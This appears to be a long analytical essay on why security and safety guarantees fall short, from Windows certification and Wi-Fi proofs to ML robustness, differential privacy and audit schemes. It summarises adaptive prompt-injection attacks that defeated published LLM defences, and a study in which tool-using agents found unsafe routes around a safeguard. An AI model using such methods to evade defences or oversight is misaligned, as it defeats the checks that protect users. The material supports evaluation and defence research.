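Publishing evidence also makes it harder for a developer to hide a convenient choice of tests. In the earlier example, a developer tried 20 sets of 50 requests and reported one set with no harmful answers. If it had to release all 1,000 answers, readers would find about 50 harmful ones.

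Cotra admits that investigators cannot publish everything. She and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, and their report left out their prompts and code. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. The visit was planned for two days, but according to METR (2026), OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data.

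Cotra's approach postpones the choice of a specification but does not avoid it. An investigator who asks whether a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching has to define "worse" and choose the situations to test. Those choices amount to a small specification and an evaluation suite, and under Cotra's proposal an outsider makes them. She also expects that the world will eventually need shared technical standards enforced on every company, but she objects to writing them before anyone understands the risk well enough.

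### Narrow guarantees with narrow labels

The critics have a strong case that nobody can yet specify everything that would make a general-purpose AI system safe. That doesn't make a specification of something smaller useless, and most of them don't say it does. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues that no fixed statement of human values can keep an AI system aligned, expressly denies that specification is useless. Galois, which sells formal verification, advises clients in *a foundation for high-assurance solutions* to apply it to the components that matter most. Ammann cites a DARPA programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

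*Containment Verification* (2026) gives an example of a narrow claim about AI. It describes a verified boundary that an agent's actions must pass through before they affect anything outside. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to act on the world. The proof also concerns a mathematical model of the boundary, which the running program might not match. It doesn't cover truthfulness or manipulation, because the boundary does not interpret the agent's words. The paper states these limits openly. A company that used the same correct proof to advertise a "verified safe" agent would mislead its customers.

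Narrow guarantees can also provide less safety than they seem to. Dantas and Nowroozi describe a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions. A safeguard blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they completed fewer than one in 20 tasks both correctly and safely. A label should therefore make clear whether a guarantee covers single actions or the whole task.

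The question of who writes the specification is not premature for systems narrow enough to specify. Engineers could prove today that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list. But someone has to decide which sequences to list, and the manufacturer can fill more orders if the list is short.

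## Do gaps in security guarantees come from self-interest or from difficulty?

A manufacturer that keeps its list of forbidden DNA sequences short may want to fill more orders, or it may not know which other sequences are dangerous. The reason affects who should write the specification. A customer or regulator would probably write a better one if developers leave things out for their own gain, but will probably leave out the same things if nobody has noticed them or knows how to state them.

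Some well-known failures of security guarantees offer evidence on this question. In one group, a company with a product to sell chose what its guarantee would cover. In the other, researchers with no product to sell proved something about a protocol or a program, and a flaw later turned up outside what the proof covered. For each case, it helps to ask who chose the exclusion, whether anyone disclosed it, and what users believed. Self-interest should produce exclusions that the author knew about and could reasonably have removed, while difficulty should produce ones that the author didn't notice or had no good way to remove.

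### Windows 2000 and a profile its buyers wrote

In October 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4. Its security target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed" community of users. The profile covers inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security and expressly excludes determined attacks by hostile, well-funded attackers. Many computers running Windows 2000 were connected to the internet, where such attackers could reach them.

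Microsoft did not write the profile used to evaluate Windows, though it seems to have picked an easy one. The US National Security Agency had published the profile in 1999, basing it on the C2 class of the Orange Book. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, points out that those requirements dated from 1985. In January 2000 the US government began to require a Common Criteria evaluation for products that handle national security information, and it offered vendors profiles to conform to. So the relying party wrote the exclusion into the profile and then asked for products that met it.

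Jarvis was answering Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist whose critique of the certificate had circulated widely. Both agree that the profile's requirements were not enough to protect a computer on the internet, but Jarvis replies that nobody had claimed they were. The security target was on a public website, where buyers could have compared it with their needs. Jarvis also corrects Shapiro's statement that evaluators inspect essentially none of the code. At EAL4, evaluators must examine a sample, although they choose its size, and they test only whether the product resists attackers of low ability.

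Buyers were unlikely to learn this from the announcements. Later versions of Windows received the same grade in 2005. *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (Schneier, 2005) quotes a news report that described the grade as the highest level granted to a commercial product. Steve Lipner, who had reviewed the Orange Book and by then worked at Microsoft, called the certificates a significant proof of the company's commitment to secure software. Schneier asked whether they instead proved that the grade wasn't worth much.

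In a comment under Schneier's post, Ray Potter, who had run a vendor's certification programme, wrote that many government customers required this profile, so Microsoft was giving them what they had asked for. He also thought it very likely that they weren't running Windows in the configuration the evaluators had examined. Darren Moffat of Sun, a competitor, commented that Sun had certified its own operating system against the same profile and another one. Sun's more specialised Trusted Solaris had also met a stricter profile with mandatory controls, which Jarvis thought Windows had no chance of meeting.

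Microsoft's self-interest can explain why it advertised the grade and stopped at this profile, but not the assumption that users are friendly. That assumption came from the government, so requiring customers to write the specification would not have changed it.

### The boundary around the IBM 4758

The IBM 4758, the module in which banks kept their keys, fits the self-interest explanation better. Its hardware had the top FIPS 140 rating and was protected by a tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The evaluation did not cover its software, called the Common Cryptographic Architecture. The software split each of the most sensitive keys into two parts for two different people, which was supposed to prevent any one person from obtaining them. But a dishonest employee who knew how to misuse the software could export the banks' keys without opening the module.

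The government wrote FIPS 140, but IBM decided what to submit. Murdoch and colleagues observe that vendors should concentrate on the components that most need assurance, but economic pressure leads them to certify whatever is most expedient. IBM could answer that customers could load other software onto the 4758, so it made sense to evaluate the hardware separately. FIPS 140 reports are public, so a bank's security staff could have checked which parts the evaluation covered. But a manager who heard only that the module had the highest possible rating would have had no reason to look.

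When Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University publicised the attack in 2001, IBM replied that it was an academic study under laboratory conditions, and that in practice a bank's physical safeguards and authorisation procedures would stop it. That reply made security depend on the bank rather than the module, but a bank whose procedures already stopped dishonest employees would have had less need for the module. IBM nevertheless changed the software within a few months.

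Difficulty also played a part. Murdoch and colleagues call the attack subtle, and in the 1990s few people had thought about attacking a security module through its permitted commands. Evaluators might have examined the software and missed the flaw. But the requirement was easy to state, since any bank could have written "no single person can learn a key". The methods for finding such attacks automatically came later. By 2005 Youn and colleagues, in *Robbing the Bank with a Theorem Prover*, had used an automated prover to rediscover a series of known attacks on the commands of bank security modules.

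### Physical attacks on secure enclaves

In the third case, the vendors drew the boundary. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected space in a computer where a program can run without the operator seeing its data. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that an enclave separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running in the enclave, so a remote customer can check the software before sending anything secret. Intel's enclaves are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

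In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on these enclaves, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with access to the computer installs a small device between the processor and its memory. The first two worked only on computers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on the newer type in current servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM compromised both SGX and SEV-SNP.

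Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. They attacked a computer that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date, and obtained a key that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With that key they could sign false attestations, which would convince a customer that an unprotected program was running in an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected AI computing while running the work outside any enclave. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail against real victims.

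Both vendors replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's earlier "out of scope statement" for this type of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company planned no mitigations and refers readers to a table in its 2020 technical paper on SEV-SNP. AMD had therefore disclosed the exclusion five years before the attack. SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel also urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to a memory encryption feature on some processors that could add protection.

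The exclusion affects which flaws a vendor treats as flaws. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, notes that TEE.fail received no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that companies use to decide what to fix. AMD did assign a CVE to *SKYFALL*, a 2026 attack that extracts data from its enclaves using software alone. A customer who follows only the catalogue will therefore hear about *SKYFALL* but not TEE.fail.

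### Trusting a landlord but not a manager

The vendors' critics think that excluding physical attacks defeats the purpose of the product. Schneier concedes that the attacks need physical access, but says "that's exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to address. A cloud company has physical access to its own servers, so an enclave that fails against anyone who can open the server does little for a customer who bought it to keep secrets from that company.

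Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), who work at Confidential.ai, a company in the same field, defend the design in *AMD SEV-SNP*. They say the customer trusts the cloud company as the owner of the building and hardware, but not as the operator of the software that manages customers' programs. They think the recent attacks confirm that AMD was right to put physical attacks outside the threat model.

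This position makes sense if the customer fears a hacker who has remotely taken control of the cloud company's software, or an administrator who can log in but cannot enter the server room. Both are probably more common threats than a technician with a home-made circuit board. The position makes less sense if the customer fears the company itself, because the same company usually runs the software and controls the server room.

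Many customers did want protection from the operator. Chuang and colleagues describe a "clear gap" between the threat model and the ways people use the product. Vendors designed server enclaves for data centres, where the operator provides physical security, but several cryptocurrency networks let anyone join with a computer at home if it produces a valid attestation. One of the affected systems, BuilderNet, processes millions of dollars a month, and a dishonest operator could have profited from other people's transactions without detection. Another, Secret, relied on a single master key that every participating computer kept in its enclave, so the researchers could obtain the whole network's key from one machine.

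The users could have read AMD's table, but other documents suggested stronger protection. In a description of TDX on Intel's website, Kodalapura lists "Simple physical attack protection" among TDX's key security objectives and gives probing the memory as an example. Intel could reply that the new attacks are not simple, though they have become cheap. Journalists have repeated the stronger claim. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), a report on another physical attack, says that someone with physical access to such a server "sees only scrambled data".

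So it is only partly true that buyers misread the guarantee. The technical papers disclosed the exclusion, as the Windows profile did, so careful readers could find it. But vendors gain when customers believe the guarantee covers more than the technical paper states, so they have little reason to correct that belief.

### Why the vendors left physical attacks out

An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted this class of attack because it encrypted the same data differently each time a program stored it. Current server enclaves produce the same encrypted text whenever the same data is stored at the same place in memory. Chuang and colleagues call the change a step back and explain that Intel made it to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, adds that Intel discontinued the older version partly because of its performance.

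So the vendors knew how to provide the protection on a small scale but not for a large server at an acceptable speed. Chuang and colleagues agree that this needs more research, and Intel has told them that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors. This is a real technical difficulty. It became a gap in the guarantee because Intel and AMD decided to sell large, fast enclaves without the protection. Customers with big workloads might have made the same choice, but a cryptocurrency network that lets strangers join from home probably would not have.

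AMD has also moved the boundary when a defence was easy to add. Asad and colleagues describe physical attacks as an "architectural" exclusion, not a gap for a later version to close. But they also report that AMD's firmware now checks at start-up for one kind of memory manipulation that researchers had demonstrated in an earlier attack, and records in the attestation that the check has finished.

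### Another attack and some repairs in 2026

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), another team, showed in *DDRop* that the problem would not go away on its own. They built a device from $159 of parts that works at full speed on current servers. Earlier attacks on the newer memory in these servers could only observe data, but DDRop can interfere with it. On Intel TDX, the team forged the attestation of an enclave they controlled, so that a program with a back door would pass as the trusted one. A stricter optional mode in TDX blocked some of their attacks but not this one.

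De Meulemeester and colleagues answer the objection about physical access. Their device requires brief physical access once, after which the attacker works entirely through software. Data-centre staff and police with a court order could arrange that access, and people who handle servers during delivery could get it before the cloud company receives the machine.

The main fixes now proposed prove who owns a computer. Under Sakurai's proposal, an organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors, and customers check it along with the usual attestation, which adds about five milliseconds. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe a similar scheme for Intel's processors in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. Such schemes would stop an attacker from passing off a computer at home as one in a guarded data centre.

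These certificates do not rule out tampering with the computer. Sakurai excludes physical attacks inside the organisation's own premises from the threat model and makes the organisation responsible for preventing them. Customers who bought enclaves to avoid trusting the operator must therefore trust the operator's physical security. That may be the best available arrangement, and it is at least explicit.

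A different problem with enclaves looks more like an oversight. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that connects customers to enclaves. The protocol checks that the right software is running but not which server is answering, so an attacker can divert a customer's connection to a compromised machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. No vendor had listed it as an exclusion, apparently because the protocol's designers had not noticed it.

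### The WPA2 proof and the key that devices installed twice

The best-known oversight of this kind concerns Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005) proved that this four-way handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side that it is dealing with the other. Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and their co-authors were mostly academics at Stanford and were not selling Wi-Fi equipment.

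Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, also academics, published *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). Their attack, known as KRACK, let someone within radio range read traffic that WPA2 was supposed to protect. Nearly every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some version of it.

The flaw arises after the handshake has delivered the key. The phone installs the key and numbers each packet it sends. It combines the key with the packet number to produce a stream of bits, which it uses to encrypt the packet. This is safe only if the phone never uses the same number twice with the same key. Because radio messages can get lost, the standard allows the access point to resend the handshake's third message. A phone that received this message again would reinstall the same key and restart its numbering. An attacker could cause this by interfering with the exchange.

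An example shows why reusing the stream is dangerous. Let ⊕ compare two strings of bits and give 1 wherever they differ. Suppose the stream is 1100 and the phone uses it for two packets, 1010 and 0110. It transmits 1010 ⊕ 1100 = 0110 and then 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 1010. Anyone who combines the two transmissions cancels out the stream and gets the difference between the packets, 0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100. If an eavesdropper can guess the first packet, perhaps because it is a standard request, they can recover the second as 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110 without learning the key.

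The 2005 theorem is therefore still true. Vanhoef and Piessens emphasised that their attack does not violate the properties earlier researchers had proved, because those proofs did not model key installation. The postcondition Q was that only the phone and the access point know the key, but the relying party wanted W, that nobody else can read the traffic. Q does not imply W if a device can install the key twice.

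Nobody seems to have chosen this exclusion to make the theorem easier to sell. Researchers studying key exchange usually stopped when both sides had the key and left encryption to a separate analysis. The 2005 paper's model had no step for installing the key, but a reader could have discovered this only by noticing that the step was missing. Wi-Fi users heard that the handshake had been proved secure and had no reason to ask when it ended.

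Many of the companies that made Wi-Fi equipment helped write the standard, but they would have had little to gain from this flaw. One of its worst versions resulted from a precaution. The standard suggested that devices erase the key from memory after installing it. Some Linux and Android devices did so, and when the third message arrived again, they installed a key made entirely of zeros.

### A proof in a wider model

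To block the KRACK attacks, manufacturers stopped their devices from reinstalling a key already in use. No one proved that this worked until three years later, when Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). Their model was the first detailed enough to contain the attacks. It includes the handshake, the encryption of data, a separate exchange for the key that a whole network shares, and a power-saving mode that can also install keys. They used it to prove that the patched protocol meets its security claims.

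The wider model required much more work. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and its mechanisms affect one another, so the researchers could not analyse each one alone and combine the results. This explains why a competent team in 2005 would stop at the handshake, and it supports the view that difficulty was the main cause. The missing step was easy to describe after 2017, but before then a researcher would have had to guess which of many omitted details mattered.

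Even the wider proof did not cover all of Wi-Fi. In 2021 Vanhoef published FragAttacks, a set of attacks on the way devices split large messages into fragments and combine small ones. Three of the flaws were in the design of Wi-Fi itself, and some dated back to 1997. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger do not list this splitting and combining among the mechanisms in their model. Independent authors had repaired one gap in the specification and left another, again with no apparent commercial reason.

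### Bugs around verified distributed systems

A single famous protocol could be a misleading example because it attracts unusual attention. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). The prototypes were IronFleet from Microsoft Research, Verdi from the University of Washington and Chapar from MIT. All three keep data consistent across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. Microsoft sells software, but it was not selling IronFleet.

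By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs. These could crash a server, return wrong answers to users or make a verification result worthless:

| Where the bug was | Number | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified program and the rest of the computer | 11 | The proof assumed that this code worked, and it didn't |
| Specification | 3 | The proved statement did not match what users needed |
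| Verification tools | 2 | The tools themselves misbehaved |

These bugs affected all three links in the argument from environment to relying party. The 11 bugs broke the first link because the proof relied on false assumptions. In Verdi, for example, a buffer in the unverified code was too small, so large packets were cut short and crashed the server. The three specification bugs broke the last link, and the two tool bugs threatened the middle one, which is supposed to be the safest.

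Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols. The bugs they did find were mostly in parts of the systems that the proofs did not cover. Eleven of the 16 bugs did not come from a weak postcondition, so a customer who rewrote the postcondition would not have prevented them. Someone would have had to test or verify the surrounding code.

IronFleet's missing clause about repeated requests is the most useful of the specification bugs for separating self-interest from difficulty. The program ensured that a payment request sent twice took effect only once, but its specification did not require this.

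A developer with something to hide would leave out clauses that its program fails, and has no need to hide one that its program satisfies. Researchers with a paper to finish benefit from an easier theorem, but a team that had already written the protection had good reason to advertise a proof of it. The team more likely forgot the clause. Later researchers built IronSpec, a tool for testing specifications, to catch such mistakes.

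### How far the cases separate motive from difficulty

The two groups differ most in what the authors knew:

| Case | Who set the limit | Where a reader could find it | What would have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | The US government wrote the profile, and Microsoft used it | In the profile | A newer profile with hostile attackers |
| IBM 4758 | IBM, under a government standard | In the public report | Analysis of the key-management software |
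| Secure enclaves | Intel and AMD | In technical papers, though other material was less clear | Stronger memory encryption, at a cost in speed or capacity |
| WPA2 handshake | Nobody deliberately | Only by noticing a missing step | A much larger model |
| Verified distributed systems | The researchers, partly by accident | Some limits in lists of assumptions, others nowhere | Tests of the unverified code and a fuller specification |

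In the vendors' cases, somebody had written the exclusion down before the failure, whereas apparently nobody had noticed the gap in the WPA2 case or in IronFleet's specification. This is roughly what one would expect if vendors choose convenient limits and researchers make honest mistakes.

The comparison between vendors and academics is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups work with different documents. The Common Criteria require vendors to list their assumptions, so exclusions in certified products tend to be ones somebody knew about. Academic papers have no section for listing everything the model leaves out. The vendors' products surely had unnoticed gaps too, and Sardar's attack on enclave connections appears to exploit one.

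The researchers' cases show that gaps arise even when there is no product to sell, and that a gap can survive for years in a published proof that experts are free to read. But these cases don't rule out self-interest as a cause of other gaps.

To measure the effect of self-interest, one would need to know how often vendors and independent authors leave serious gaps in similar guarantees. Suppose 40 of every 100 vendor guarantees had one. If independent authors left gaps in 35 of every 100, using them instead of vendors would prevent only about an eighth of the failures. If they left gaps in 10, it would prevent three-quarters. The five cases are consistent with either scenario. People study guarantees like these because they failed spectacularly or because the proofs were famous, and nobody has counted the ones that held. Operating systems, bank modules and research prototypes also differ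 in too many ways for a fair comparison.

A more modest question is what a different author would have changed in each case. A bank writing the requirements for the IBM 4758 would almost certainly have included the software that guarded its keys, although the evaluators might still have missed the flaw. An enclave specification written by customers who distrusted the operator would have covered physical attacks. No large server enclave could have met it, and the cryptocurrency networks would have known not to rely on one. The product would have been the same, but fewer people would have used it for jobs it could not do securely.

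Having someone else write the specification would have helped less in the other cases. The government had already written the Windows profile. A Wi-Fi user could have asked for private traffic in one sentence, but someone would still have had to find out which parts of a 3,000-page standard that privacy depended on. A bank would probably have told the IronFleet team that no payment may happen twice, but it would not have found the undersized buffer in Verdi.

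## Do developer-chosen tests overstate the safety of machine learning systems?

Machine learning allows a closer comparison than the cases of Windows, Wi-Fi and bank modules, because researchers can change a single term of a test that a system passed and run it again. When they have done this for several kinds of guarantee, systems that had looked nearly perfect often did much worse, and some failed almost completely. But as in the earlier cases, critics choose which guarantees to attack, so these drops may be larger than average.

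### Certified robustness and the pictures it leaves out

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. An attacker can often make it give the wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. Certified robustness is a proof that rules out some of these alterations. For a classifier f, a picture x and a distance ε, it establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ within distance ε of x.

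The developer chooses ε and how to measure distance. For small colour photographs, researchers often let each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, change by up to 8. The certificate then covers an attacker who changes every value by up to 8, but not someone who brightens the whole picture by 10. It also doesn't cover shifting a picture with a sharp edge one pixel to the left, because a pixel on that edge can go from black to white, a change of 255.

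Another common measure squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the limit, ε, is 0.5, an attacker may change a single value by half its range. But brightening the whole picture evenly can add only 0.5 ÷ √3072, or about 0.009, to each value. That is about two steps out of 255, a smaller change than a cloud passing over the sun would cause.

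The formula also requires only that the label stays the same, not that it is right. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that exploits this by changing a picture by much more than ε, but in ways that people hardly notice. The classifier gives the altered picture the wrong label and issues a strong certificate for it. The certificate is true, because all the pictures close to the altered one get the same wrong label. A car that photographs an altered stop sign has no picture of the original to compare it with, so it can't detect that the certificate applies only to pictures close to the altered one. The paper concedes that its attack doesn't invalidate any certificates, but warns against treating them as a sign that a label is correct.

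A certificate can help an attacker. If it proves that no alteration below a certain size will work, the attacker can skip those and start with larger ones. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses certificates in its search. The attack found the smallest successful alteration 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its typical alteration was more than 10% smaller.

Like the water tank's certificate, these certificates are most useful when disturbances have a known size, such as electrical noise in a camera. They are a poor guide to how a classifier will handle weather, shadows or a person who can repaint the sign.

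### The privacy parameter in Apple's software

Differential privacy also has a parameter called ε, but here it limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the output of a computation. Let M be a procedure that adds random noise to its results, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's information. M is differentially private if, for every set of outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

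A developer can truthfully call a system differentially private whether its privacy parameter ε is 1 or 16. One person's data can make an output up to about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and up to about 8.9 million times as likely when ε is 16.

A phone answering a yes-or-no question about its owner can satisfy the definition by giving the wrong answer with probability 1 ÷ (e^ε + 1). That probability is 27% if ε is 1 and 12% if ε is 2. If ε is 16, only about one answer in 8.9 million is wrong, which gives the owner almost no protection.

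In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy when it collected some kinds of data, so that users' information would be private even from Apple. It did not say what ε was. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by taking the software apart and watching it run. Apple used an ε of 1 or 2 for each item of data. But a person who sends several items loses some privacy with each, and the standard way to bound the total is to add up the values of ε:

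| Type of data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

Apple renewed the allowance every day and carried over any unused amount, so there was no lifetime limit. Macs did not yet collect links into apps, which reduced their actual daily total to 6, compared with 14 on iPhones.

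Experts preferred much lower figures. Francis writes in *differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* that theorists generally agree an ε below 0.1 is very safe and one below 1 is probably acceptable. 9to5Mac reported that Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, said "anything much bigger than one" was not very reassuring.

McSherry gave Wired the example of someone with a one-in-a-million medical condition whose phone reports it every day with an ε of 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, a single report can raise the odds that the person has the condition from one in a million to roughly even. A second report multiplies the odds by 1.2 million again, which makes the company practically certain. Two weeks of daily reports with an ε of 1 also add up to 14, so a low ε for each report gives little protection to someone who keeps their phone for years.

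Apple strongly disputed the research, according to Wired. It had already said publicly that it limits the number of submissions, attaches no identifiers to them and periodically deletes them from its servers. A company that can't tell which reports came from the same phone can't combine them. But users then have to trust Apple to keep the reports separate, and the point of the announcement was that they wouldn't have to.

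Apple could also change the numbers without telling anyone. It doubled the daily allowance for new words between two versions of the Mac software. Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily total had risen by at least 29 in a test version of the next iPhone software. They praised Apple for adopting the method, and asked it to publish its values and let users adjust them.

Researchers at Imperial College London showed that someone with Apple's data could infer a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings (Brogan, *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*).

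### Proofs of accuracy on data the developer has seen

Suppose an insurer uses an AI model to approve or deny claims. A regulator wants to know that the model is accurate, but the insurer wants to keep the model secret. A zero-knowledge proof can satisfy both by letting the insurer prove that its model gets at least 95% of a set of test cases right without revealing anything else about the model. The insurer also publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the model but prevents the insurer from switching to another one after the audit.

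The proof covers only the test cases, but the regulator cares about how the model treats future customers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an insurer can exploit this gap if it sees the test cases before committing to a model. The insurer adds every test case to its training data with the correct answer, then surrounds each one with almost identical invented cases marked "deny". A model trained on this data answers the test cases correctly and denies nearly everyone else.

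In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on new cases from the same source. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, since these were yes-or-no decisions. Another experiment measured fairness as the difference between the shares of men and women who received a favourable decision. The difference was close to 0 on the audit data but close to 1 on new data, where almost everyone of one sex and almost no one of the other received a favourable decision.

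A proof that the insurer trained the model correctly would not help the regulator, because the insurer trained it correctly on manipulated data. A statistical comparison of the training data with the audit data can also fail, because the insurer can add copies of the audit cases to the training data until the averages match.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for such audits. Three resisted the attack, three were vulnerable, and three would be vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, an option their designers had suggested. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is sound. As with the WPA2 handshake, the proofs are correct but establish less than the relying party needs.

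The remedy is for the insurer to commit to its model before the auditor draws new test cases at random, and to produce its proof only after the draw. With n test cases, the chance that the error rate on the test differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²).

For example, suppose the regulator wants an error rate of no more than 5%. It draws 10,000 cases and accepts any model that gets at most 7% of them wrong. With δ at 2 percentage points, the formula gives a model whose true error rate is above 9% less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing. A model that meets the 5% target has less than the same chance of failing.

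The insurer has now seen those 10,000 cases, so the regulator needs new ones for the next audit. The regulator also has to draw them from the people who will make claims. If it samples only last year's customers and the insurer then expands into another country, the calculation no longer applies.

The remedy doesn't work for certificates of differential privacy, because these concern the training data, which the developer has to supply. A developer can enter the same person's record many times. The usual calculation assumes that each person appears once, so 14 copies of a record can turn a certified ε of 1 into an actual ε of 14 for that person. Having each person sign their own record might prevent this, but Luck and colleagues leave open how to do it efficiently.

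### Defences that had met only old attacks

Choosing an ε for text is hard because adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Developers therefore mostly rely on tests when they try to protect language models from jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful material, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads on a user's behalf.

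Many developers test their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, which in effect assumes that attackers never learn anything about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

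Nasr and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on the same models. The table shows the percentage of simulated office and travel tasks in which a prompt injection succeeded. The adaptive attack could make up to 800 attempts at each task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
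| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defence. A developer who used this attack to test a new defence on that model could have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. Good and bad systems would both pass this test, as they would the easy test in the persuasion game.

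Some defences still helped against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the text to help the model tell trusted instructions from other material, reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, did best on Gemini. But Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. A developer who reported only the blocked attacks would hide this drop in performance.

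Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, information that a real attacker might lack, such as a filter's confidence score. But keeping a defense's workings secret gave only limited protection. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the attack got past the MELON defense 76% of the time with no knowledge of how MELON worked, and 95% with full knowledge.

How safe a defence appears also depends on whether a test counts the scenarios in which an attack succeeded or the share of attempts that did. More than 500 people entered a contest to break several of the defences, with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated attack had also tried, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. Yet most individual attempts failed. When the defence MELON protected one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions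 worked, compared with 11.1% without it.

Suppose each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 800 times then has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.996^800 ≈ 0.96). The developer could correctly say that the defence blocks 99.6% of attacks, and a critic could correctly say that a determined attacker nearly always gets through. The first claim is relevant to someone worried about an occasional careless attack, and the second to someone with a persistent enemy.

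These models are more than a year old, so the percentages don't describe current products. Nasr and colleagues also left out one type of defence, in which an AI agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. Their attacks could not have succeeded against it in most of the scenarios, because instructions hidden in the text can't change a plan that is already fixed. This defence suits only some tasks, since an agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next can't plan everything beforehand.

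The goal of a test may matter more than who runs it. Model Armor is a Google product, and several of the researchers who broke it work at Google DeepMind.

### Publishing the best of 27 scores

The best documented case of developers choosing which of their own scores to publish comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the one they prefer. Its ranking is based on these votes and does not measure safety.

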